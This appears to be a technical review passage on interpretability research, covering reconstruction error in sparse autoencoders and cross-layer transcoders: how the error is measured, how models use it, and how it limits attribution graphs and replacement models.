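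The number of features needed to reduce the error grows quickly with dimension. With one active feature per token, halving the squared error takes about 1.4 times as many features on a one-dimensional curve, but about 32 times as many on a smooth ten-dimensional surface. If an SAE can't add that many features, its error would appear to have reached a floor.

Zaher and colleagues tested the idea on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they estimated the curvature of the activations and their intrinsic dimension, meaning how many independent ways they vary locally. These measurements predicted how quickly the error fell with dictionary size better than a layer's depth did, even for blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit. At the six layers with enough SAE sizes to fit a floor, the floor was higher where curvature and dimension were higher.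 However, this result comes from only three layers in each model, and other properties of the activations could vary along with curvature and dimension.

Zaher and colleagues' controlled experiment is stronger evidence about the mechanism. They trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature for 9%. At the largest dictionary size, curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the remaining error, and dimension for 23%. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. But the largest dictionary had only 4,096 features, and the researchers leave open whether the error floor would persist however large the dictionary became.

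Curved concepts could hold knowledge, since many quantities scientists care about vary continuously. But the error would usually contain only the fine detail, such as the exact position between two features on the circle, and the rest of the concept would be in the dictionary, in pieces. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to scatter a manifold over many features, some of which respond to a narrow range of values and some of which overlap. Even when the reconstruction is good, a reader may not notice that these features belong together. Their method for finding such groups looks for features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

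The shape of a concept can also prevent a group of features from isolating it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies SAEs in which each feature is active whenever its score is above zero. In these SAEs, the inputs that activate every feature in a group form a region with no dents or holes. If French contracts sat in the middle of all the other contracts, no finite group of features could pick out all the others and exclude the French ones, however large the dictionary. The proof does not carry over directly to TopK SAEs, whose regions can have dents. The limit on isolating a concept can exist even when the reconstruction error is zero.

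### Errors from the SAE itself

Encoder error occurs when the encoder selects the wrong features or assigns the wrong strengths even though the dictionary contains a better combination. This can happen when feature directions overlap, because the encoder scores each feature with a single weighted sum.

Engels and colleagues measured the encoder error by keeping the sparse autoencoder's directions fixed and replacing its encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that builds up a combination of features separately for each token. With the same number of active features as the original encoder, the search lowered the total fraction of variance unexplained by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The search is greedy and may miss the best combination, so the true encoder error could be larger, but it looks like a minor part of the total.

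Encoder error does not completely hide a concept, because the concept already has a feature that a reader could find on other tokens. But it could mislead someone who reads a single token closely. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that improving the encoder does not show that the selected features are the concepts people intended.

Introduced error is broader, and includes slightly wrong directions as well as the merging and absorption described earlier. If the interpretation by Engels and colleagues is right, introduced error accounts for most of the nonlinear error, which is about 60% of the remaining error at 10 million features. More than half of the remaining error would then be little more than distorted copies of concepts the dictionary already has, and ignoring it would lose almost no knowledge.

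But the evidence for this interpretation is indirect. Besides the superposition problem, some of the nonlinear error can be traced to earlier parts of the network, since SAE reconstructions from the preceding components predicted between 4% and 14% of it. The SAE's own output predicted 50%, but partly because the nonlinear error is calculated from that output.

### Noise

The last candidate is noise, which by definition contains no knowledge. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that it may explain the floor, because extra features would hardly reduce the error from any unstructured variation in the activations. A network's computation is normally deterministic, so noise here would mean variation that follows no pattern and does nothing useful, such as leftover interference between features.

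Noise probably explains only some of the floor. If it had the same strength on every token, it would not explain why large and small SAEs reconstruct the same tokens badly. Adding the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction also improves the model's predictions, which would be surprising if the model did not use it. Neither argument is decisive, because noise could be stronger on some tokens, and later layers might work better only because the activation is closer to those they received in training. It would also be hard to distinguish noise from a very large number of rare features with an SAE, which has too few latents to reconstruct either.

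## What the error does inside the model

The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it, so researchers replace, remove or restore the error and see how the model's predictions change.

### Loss recovered

In the most common experiment, substitution, researchers run the model up to one layer, replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. In the French contract example, the later layers would receive (3, 1.2, 1.6), with no trace of "deadline". If the model then predicts the next words less well, it was probably using what the SAE dropped.

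Researchers score the predictions by their loss. On each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and lower is better. Papers often turn the loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) ÷ (L_zero − L_model)

Here L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.5 and 12. Although the SAE then recovers 95% of the loss, the rise of 0.5 means the probability the model gives the right token falls by about 39% on (geometric) average.

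The score is inflated because L_zero is so high. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the network has computed up to that layer. Guessing evenly among 50,000 possible tokens would give a lower loss, 10.8. In the example, a far weaker language model with a loss of 3 would still score 90%.

The score also depends on where researchers insert the SAE. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Zeroing one MLP's output does much less harm than zeroing the residual stream. If zeroing the MLP's output raised the loss from 2.0 to only 2.6, an SAE that raised it to 2.5 would recover 17%, though the damage to the model would be the same.

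Other definitions avoid the zero baseline, but their scores are hard to compare with scores that use it. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, uses 2 − L_SAE ÷ L_model, which gives 75% for the SAE above that recovered 95%. The log also describes how an SAE can score better on variance explained while preserving the model's behaviour less well.

A more informative measure is the training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the damaged one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports this for an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. That result is for one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through the network requires inserting SAEs at many layers, which usually does more damage.

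The compute comparison requires a curve of loss against compute for similar models, which few papers provide. It also matches only the average loss, so the damaged GPT-4 may have lost different knowledge from what a smaller model lacks. Still, people would presumably want to learn much of what separates a frontier model from one trained on a tenth of the compute, and a decomposition can score 95% or more despite a gap of that size.

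### How little computation the likeliest word needs

An incomplete copy of a model can score well partly because the easiest part of a prediction uses very little of the network. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measured how little that part uses in ten language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, on about 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia.

The method represents the model's computation on each passage as a graph. Each edge is one contribution to an activation. It can be an MLP's output, an activation passed on unchanged, or the information that one attention head brings from one token to another. A 100-token passage in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer gives about 5 million edges. The method starts at the final prediction and works backwards, each time adding the available edge that supplies the largest share of the activation it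 feeds. When it reaches a fixed number of edges, it sets all the others to zero and compares the new prediction with the original.

Recovering the model's most likely next token took about 0.1% of the edges. With 1% of the edges, the method recovered the tokens that make up the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Going beyond 60% took about ten times as many edges, and from there the number of edges grew roughly exponentially with the share of the probability recovered. The small initial set of edges relied mostly on early layers, and the edges added to recover more of the probability came increasingly from attention in later layers.

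The 0.1% figure makes the core sound smaller than it is, because attention accounts for more than 99% of all edges. In the 100-token example, 0.1% is about 5,000 edges. In Qwen3-14B, one of the models, about a fifth of the core's edges were MLP outputs. The same proportion in the example would be about 1,000 of the 3,100 MLP outputs, or about a third of all the MLP computation on that passage.

The models also needed somewhat more edges on passages where they were less certain (average correlation 0.22). They needed fewer on passages where the most likely next token was a common word (correlations between −0.22 and −0.45 across the models).

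Kervadec and colleagues studied edges between whole components, not SAE features. Their method also selects edges by size, and the selected edges aren't necessarily the ones that matter, so a better method might find smaller graphs. Setting edges to zero can also push activations outside their normal range. But if the pattern holds for decompositions into features, an approximation would tend to get common and predictable words right first and lose the rarer predictions. Since average loss includes many easy tokens, a modest rise could hide much larger damage on the difficult ones.

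### Comparing the error with random noise

In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that SAE errors did much more harm than random changes of the same size, which suggests that the SAEs dropped more than unimportant detail. He ran public SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose activations have 768 numbers, on two million tokens. For each activation x, he compared the effect of substituting the SAE's reconstruction x̂ with the effect of substituting a random point at the same distance from x.

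To measure the effect, he used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of predictions across every possible next token:

KL = Σ p ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability the original model gives to a token, q is the probability after the substitution, and the sum runs over all tokens. The sum is zero when the predictions are identical. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it would not change if a substitution altered only the probabilities of other tokens.

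SAE reconstructions in the residual stream produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as random changes of the same size, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. SAEs tend to shorten activations, but shortening the original activation by the same amount barely changed the predictions, so this did not explain the gap. A few extreme tokens did not explain it either, since the whole distribution had shifted.

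The damage varied by token, however. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with 500 random changes to the same activation. Some reconstructions did about as much harm as the average random change, while many did far more. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, but he found no correlation between the gap and how common the token was. Rare words were therefore not the main source of the problem, although a common word can appear in a context involving a rare concept.

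Gurnee took the result as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors and may miss important parts of what the model represents. But he also suggested that random changes might be an unfair comparison. Suppose that activations use only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and that the model ignores the others. About half of a random change's squared length then falls in the ignored dimensions. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so an error entirely within the 500 useful dimensions would cause about twice the divergence of a random change of the same length. By the same reasoning, this could explain a ratio of 4.5 only if activations used about 22% of the dimensions.

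A commenter on the post argued that the result might even count in favour of SAEs. In a network that relies on superposition, later layers probably filter out weak signals, because many of them are interference. A random change in 768 dimensions has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction, so it changes many features slightly and the later layers remove most of it. An error that consists of a few features at the wrong strength is concentrated in those features, so the later layers don't filter it out.

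#### A fairer baseline

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, looked for a fairer kind of random change. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had previously moved the current activation towards a random one with realistic statistics. This subtracts part of the current activation, which does a lot of harm by itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved the current activation along the difference between two other random activations. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a combination of features, so the change stays within the directions the model uses.

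With this baseline, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, changes along the new directions produced nearly the same divergence as SAE reconstructions, across SAEs with different L0. Using real activations in place of random ones made little difference. The match was less close at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim leave open why the match depends on the layer.

The reconstruction error therefore seems to do about as much harm as a typical change in content of the same size. This removes the evidence that SAEs systematically drop the most important parts of an activation. It does not show that the error is harmless, because a typical change in content affects the model much more than a random change that lies mostly in unused dimensions.

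A large SAE error can have little effect on the model's predictions. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve those predictions rather than the activation itself. Their reconstructions are usually much further from the true activation than those of standard SAEs, but they change the predictions little. Lee and Heimersheim extended these error vectors to greater lengths and found that the divergence in the model's predictions stayed low and then rose sharply. The later layers are evidently insensitive to much of such an error, up to a certain length.

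*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds artificial activations out of SAE features. Real activations sit on plateaus, meaning that small changes around them hardly affect the model's predictions. The artificial activations came closer to real ones when their features followed the statistics and geometry of real combinations, but they still had no such plateaus. The paper concludes that real activations are more than a "bag" of SAE features. A list of active features would also miss something about how the features fit together, even if every feature on the list were correct.

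### Removing the error from a circuit

Substitution gives one number for a whole text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) examined single tasks in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and treated each feature and each reconstruction error as a node in a graph of the computation. They then kept the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the task, which together are called a circuit.

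Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. To see how much of this behaviour a circuit explains, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) ÷ (m_model − m_empty)

where m measures how strongly the network prefers one verb form over the other. In m_empty every node has its average value, and in m_model the network is intact. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

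Fewer than 100 nodes, some of them SAE errors, explained most of the behaviour, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Removing all the residual-stream errors severely damaged performance, even though SAE errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. *RelP* (2025) estimates each node's effect in a different way and finds the same pattern. It makes sense that residual-stream errors matter more, because they affect the sum of everything earlier layers have added, while an attention or MLP error affects what one component adds.

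Marks and colleagues also did the reverse experiment. When they removed only a few of the most important features and left every error in place, the model could no longer do the task. So the errors could not replace those features, and the model needed both.

The circuits that people can read explain much less. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand, and the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21. Its nodes can be interpreted as a coherent mechanism, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the relative clause, and the number information then moves to the end of the clause, where the model uses it to choose the verb.

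### Restoring what the error feeds

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Taras Kutsyk, Tim Hua and two colleagues investigated why removing the residual-stream errors is so damaging. They studied the same kind of sentence, such as "The girls that the assistants hate", in Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope SAEs.

They first found that average faithfulness can mislead. If the intact model barely prefers one verb form, the formula's denominator is close to zero and the score can take extreme values. So they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, which lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The new average still combined two very different results, since the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

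They then set the residual-stream error on the last token to its average value at every layer except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. With the errors still held at their averages, they reset about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their values in the intact model. Faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the experiment. When they set the errors to zero instead, restoring 100 features in layers 16 to 19 brought faithfulness back to 1.

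The result suggests that the errors matter mainly because later features depend on them. The model seems to use something in the errors of earlier layers to determine, for example, that the subject is plural, and by layer 18 the answer appears as an interpretable feature. If the same is true of knowledge, someone could find the conclusion in the dictionary without knowing how the model reached it. However, the dictionary already had features for the answer to this grammatical task, so the experiment can't show what happens to a concept that has none.

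Kutsyk and colleagues had expected that restoring a single "plural subject" feature at layer 18 would be enough, but it wasn't. They also removed errors from a few neighbouring layers at a time. Removing them from small groups of early layers had little effect, but removing them from layers 11 to 18 together cut faithfulness to about 0.3. Removing ordinary features from a similar stretch of early or middle layers did less harm, even when those features had a larger estimated effect in total. These comparisons are noisy, because networks can partly make up for a missing component.

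Their preferred explanation was cross-layer superposition, in which the model builds a feature gradually over several layers. An SAE trained on a single layer might have no feature for the partly built versions, which would then end up in the error. They also considered simpler explanations, including ordinary features that the SAEs had missed. To tell these apart, they tried to train a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers, but too many of its features were dead for the test to work.

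#### An objection from the comments

A commenter suggested a more mundane explanation, based on the split between linear and nonlinear error. If the nonlinear part is mostly a distortion that the SAE introduces, adding it back would undo the distortion. Later layers would then work again only because they received the kind of activation they were trained on, so the error need not contain any information about the sentence.

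Kutsyk replied that this does not explain another result. When he and his colleagues replaced an error in the original run with its value from a run on a different sentence, such as one with a singular subject, the model shifted towards the verb form that suited the other sentence. An error that only kept activations in their normal range should not do that. The commenter agreed that this made the objection much weaker, though both effects could be present.

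They also agreed that repeating the removal and restoration separately for the linear and nonlinear parts of the error could settle the matter. The closest existing evidence is a test by Engels and colleagues, in which restoring each part recovered the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. That test used ordinary text and measured overall loss, so it does not show which part carries the information about the subject.

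### Reading knowledge from features and from raw activations

These experiments show that the model uses the error, but not how much someone who reads only the features would miss. We can estimate that by training a linear probe to detect a concept from the raw activation, training another detector on the SAE's features, and comparing the two. If the SAE kept the concept and gave it a clear feature, the second detector should do at least as well, and it should learn from fewer examples because it has less to sort through.

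Raw activations have mostly given better results. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well detectors of harmful intent in users' requests worked on kinds of request that differed from the training examples. The SAE-based detectors did worse than linear probes on the raw activations, which also took little compute. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

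*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison that included difficult conditions for training a probe. SAE-based probes did better than standard methods on some datasets. To check whether this was more than luck, the researchers added SAE probes to a set of standard methods, which did not consistently improve the overall results. SAEs also looked promising at first for finding spurious patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods could match them. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the lead researchers, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for such tasks.

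A weaker SAE probe could mean that the information is in the error, in which case extracting it requires a better reconstruction. The information could also be in the dictionary but spread over many features that a detector struggles to combine, and then the remedy is a better way of grouping features.

Features did also help on some tasks. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were of one gender and all the nurses of the other, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then read the features it used and removed those unrelated to profession. On balanced data, its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* counts this among several promising results but notes that each examines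 a single example in detail, with baselines of varying rigour. Still, a person found something in the model without knowing beforehand which signal to look for.

Hua also trained probes directly on the reconstruction error. In one experiment, the model read statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", and the probes tried to detect properties such as whether the statement was true, or combinations of those properties. Probes could do this from the error alone, but they could also do it with high accuracy from the reconstruction, so both contained information about the same properties. At first, probes on the error were more accurate than probes on the reconstruction or the full activation. When Hua used a better training method on a wider collection of datasets, probes on the full activation were the most accurate.

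A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. When Hua pushed the model's activations along the probes' directions to make it judge statements as true or false, the direction from the error had less effect than the others. Some of what a probe can read in the error may therefore make little difference to the model's answers.

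## How the error enters replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing one layer's activation with its reconstruction shows how much a model relies on the error at that layer. Tracing a computation from the prompt to the output requires decomposing every layer, and each layer's error then feeds into the layers after it.

The most detailed method for building replacement models and attribution graphs comes from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method rewrites a model's MLP computations as sparse features and graphs how those features influence one another on a single prompt, with the leftover error as separate nodes. The paper applies it to 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's released models.

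### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP in one layer. If a concept stays active through ten layers, ten transcoders may each learn a feature for it, and a reader then has to work through a chain of near-copies. A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, has features that read from one layer and write to many:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

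Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the strengths of the features that read from that layer, and ŷ_ℓ is the CLT's estimate of the true MLP output y_ℓ. The columns of D_k→ℓ are the directions that layer k's features write into layer ℓ. For example, a layer 3 feature reads the residual stream only at layer 3, but it can help rebuild the MLP output there and at every later layer.

Training adjusts all the layers together to lower

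loss = Σ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d_i‖ × a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. The vector d_i joins all of feature i's output directions end to end, and λ and c are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a strongly active feature is close to a fixed amount.

The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, averaged across layers. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token, and its error was 21.7%. Haiku is the more capable model and presumably holds more that a reader would want to learn, but its CLT had nearly twice the error, even with more features in total and more active at once.

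### How errors compound

To build the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues run the original network but overwrite each MLP output with the CLT's estimate, leaving attention to work as usual. During training, the CLT reads only activations from the original network, but in the replacement model it reads a residual stream that already contains its own errors from earlier layers.

A small error can grow because features have thresholds. Suppose an early layer should write "legal contract" at strength 2 and the CLT writes it at 1.6. If a later feature for "breach of contract" needs at least 1.8 to activate, it stays at zero, and its effects on later features and the output are lost too.

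With the largest CLT in place, 18L's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test set included only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text could well be higher because this filter removed the easy prompts, though it also removed prompts that the original model got wrong. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features matched less often.

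Low error at each layer does not guarantee that the whole replacement model's predictions will match the original's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured both for transcoders and for sparsified versions of the models' own neurons. The transcoders' fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell between those of two neuron-based variants, but their replacement models diverged from the original predictions substantially more than those built from any neuron-based variant.

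### Restoring the error for one prompt

Since the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, Ameisen and colleagues study each prompt with a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record what it does, and make two further changes to the replacement model:

- They fix the attention patterns, the weights that set how much each token draws from each earlier token, at their recorded values. They do the same with the numbers by which the network rescales its activations before each step.
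- At every token and layer, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate.

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model exactly, however poor the CLT is. Even a CLT with no features would give an exact match, because the added error would supply every MLP output in full. The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. Judging the features requires measuring how much of the computation they account for and how much the added error does.

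Fixing the attention patterns and rescaling makes the influence of one feature on another linear. The strength of an edge in the attribution graph is

edge from s to t = strength of s × weight from s to t

An edge's weight sums the contributions along every path from the source's output directions to the target's input direction, either directly through the residual stream or through attention. A feature's activation before its threshold is applied is the sum of its incoming edge weights.

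The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible next tokens, and the error nodes, one for each token and layer. An error node has edges going out but none coming in. If the CLT had no "deadline" feature, a graph for the French contract might show an error node at some layer pushing the model towards a date, but not what the node represents or what produced it.

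In one example, 18L completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has one path each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs from features for the word to features for saying its first letter, and then to features for saying "DAG". Suppressing the features for "Group" weakened the features for saying "G", as expected from the graph.

### Completeness and replacement scores

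Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from error nodes. They drop the signs of the edge weights and scale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of the paths from it to the output.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt tokens rather than at error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

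In the smallest useful graph, the output draws 0.7 of its input from one feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature draws 0.6 from the prompt and 0.4 from another error node. There are three paths:

prompt → feature → output: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

error → feature → output: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

error → output: 0.30

The replacement score is 0.42, because the other 0.58 starts at error nodes. For completeness, the output has an influence of 1 on itself and the feature has an influence of 0.7, so

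completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 0.7) = 1.12 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.66

The replacement score is lower because it excludes any path that contains an error, whereas completeness still counts the steps on that path that features explain.

One of the paper's example graphs, for the patent-office phrase "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37, probably because the paths were longer. If a share c of every node's input comes from features or the prompt, a share c^n remains after a path of n steps. Graphs for another prompt had average path lengths of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, and 0.80^2.3 is about 0.60, while 0.78^3.7 is about 0.40. The match is partly luck, since the path lengths come from a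 different prompt, but the calculation shows how losing a fifth of the input at each step can leave more than half of the explanation missing.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so before reading it the researchers prune the nodes and edges with the least influence, and they count the pruned nodes as error. For another acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 for 55 nodes and 0.58 for 27 nodes. The simplified diagrams that illustrate the findings are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

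#### What can raise a score

A transcoder with a larger error can still get a higher score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder on the same 100 prompts, and the JumpReLU version came second on replacement despite having the worst FVU. The paper attributes this to the JumpReLU version's 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for its two TopK designs. More active features mean more edges into each node, so the error's edge is a smaller share of the total. The paper's own design beat the per-layer version at the same budget by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness.

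Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source code for training CLTs and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its CLTs explained only 70% to 80% of the variance, so they probably left more error than the largest CLT for 18L. The models also differ, and the prompts may differ in difficulty.

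The scores also treat all influence alike, although the part of a computation we most want to understand may carry little of it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model has to choose "an" over "a" because the next word will be "accountant". The graph contained features for "accountant" that helped the model choose "an". These features carried only a small share of the influence, and Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest runs through features that recognise the need for an article and raise "a" and "an" together. Still, setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five improved its choices in cases it had got wrong. If the CLT or transcoder had missed those features, both scores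 might have barely changed, even though the graph would have lost the only part that shows planning.

### When error nodes hide the answer

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the error hides the mechanism. Someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled letters with odd capitalization, to write malware that steals passwords, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They think so much error is unsurprising for text so unlike the CLT's training data.

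The problem also occurs on ordinary prompts. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reported replicating the method on smaller open models. They found many sensible graphs. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", and the graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin. But they wrote that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

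Lowering the reconstruction error does not always improve the replacement score. The same groups added a linear connection with no sparsity limit to per-layer transcoders for GPT-2, which reduced the error but did not improve the score. They suspect that the connection carried errors forward from earlier layers. They also trained transcoders to preserve the model's final predictions, which improved the replacement model's predictions but not its replacement score.

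Ameisen and colleagues count mismatches between a feature node's label and what the feature responds to as another major source of error, which error nodes don't record. In their study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they first labelled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. They caught the mistake because they could check the feature on all 10,000 possible additions, which nobody can do for a feature about refusals or contracts.

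### Missing attention

The graphs show what information moves from one token to another, but not why the model moved it, because the method fixes the attention patterns in advance. In the acronym example, the word "National" has little influence on the output, and the researchers suspect that its main role was to direct attention.

Sometimes the choice of where to attend is the whole computation. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Transformers do this with induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt".

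A multiple-choice question shows how this could hide knowledge. Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, and answered "B", for 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that marks tokens following "(B)". It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers then searched by hand and found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers. Changing those features showed that they mattered, but the researchers could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

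The completeness and replacement scores do not reflect this gap because they measure only how well the features account for MLP outputs. An edge that passes through a fixed attention pattern counts as explained, so the "Sally" graph could have a replacement score close to 1 and still contain none of the reasoning.

Tracing attention is possible in principle, because the score that decides how much one token attends to another is a sum over pairs of features, one on each token. It is difficult because there are so many pairs. With a hundred active features on each token, a single attention head has 10,000 pairs for every two tokens, and the relevant computation may be spread over several heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns by these feature interactions and add the result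 to attribution graphs.

Public tools for studying attention have begun to appear. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features and graphs, offers a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that builds graphs with a readable substitute for attention layers and traces what caused the attention. Anthropic has added *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an interactive tool for studying single attention heads. But Draye and colleagues still hold attention fixed in their open library and list tracing it as an important next step. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a Google model that reads images, also holds attention fixed.

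### Inactive features

An attribution graph also omits inactive features, although a model's answer can depend on which features were suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it does not know, a researcher has to find out why these "can't answer" features were inactive, but they don't appear in the graph.

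Including every inactive feature would add tens of millions of nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in only one prompt of each pair. This works when a researcher already suspects what the model is suppressing, which is less likely when the aim is to find something nobody knows.

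### The right output by the wrong route

Training rewards a transcoder for matching MLP outputs, not the steps that produced them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the difference on a small hand-built network whose steps are all known.

The network takes four on-or-off inputs, a, b, c and d, and computes whether exactly one of a and b is on and exactly one of c and d is on. Four neurons in its first layer check the two pairs separately, and a single neuron in its second layer combines the results. A CLT and per-layer transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs, both reproduced the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders also recovered the two steps, but the CLT learned a lookup table with no features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true and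 wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. Four others handled the false cases.

The real network cannot skip its second layer, since removing the neuron there destroys the answer. But a graph built from this CLT would have no error, so its completeness and replacement scores would both be 1 even though it would show the wrong mechanism.

The sparsity penalty favors having one early feature write the results of later steps over giving those steps features of their own, because the joined vector d_i lengthens only slowly as a feature writes to more layers. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of nine layers has a joined vector of length 3, while nine separate features would have a total length of 9.

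A lookup table of this kind becomes impractical as problems grow. With twenty pairs of inputs instead of two, it would need about a million features for the true cases alone, while the two-step method would need 41 neurons. A CLT for a real language model may therefore have to follow more of the model's actual steps.

The same researchers found signs of shortcuts in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers of a CLT, whereas with per-layer transcoders all layers contributed about equally.

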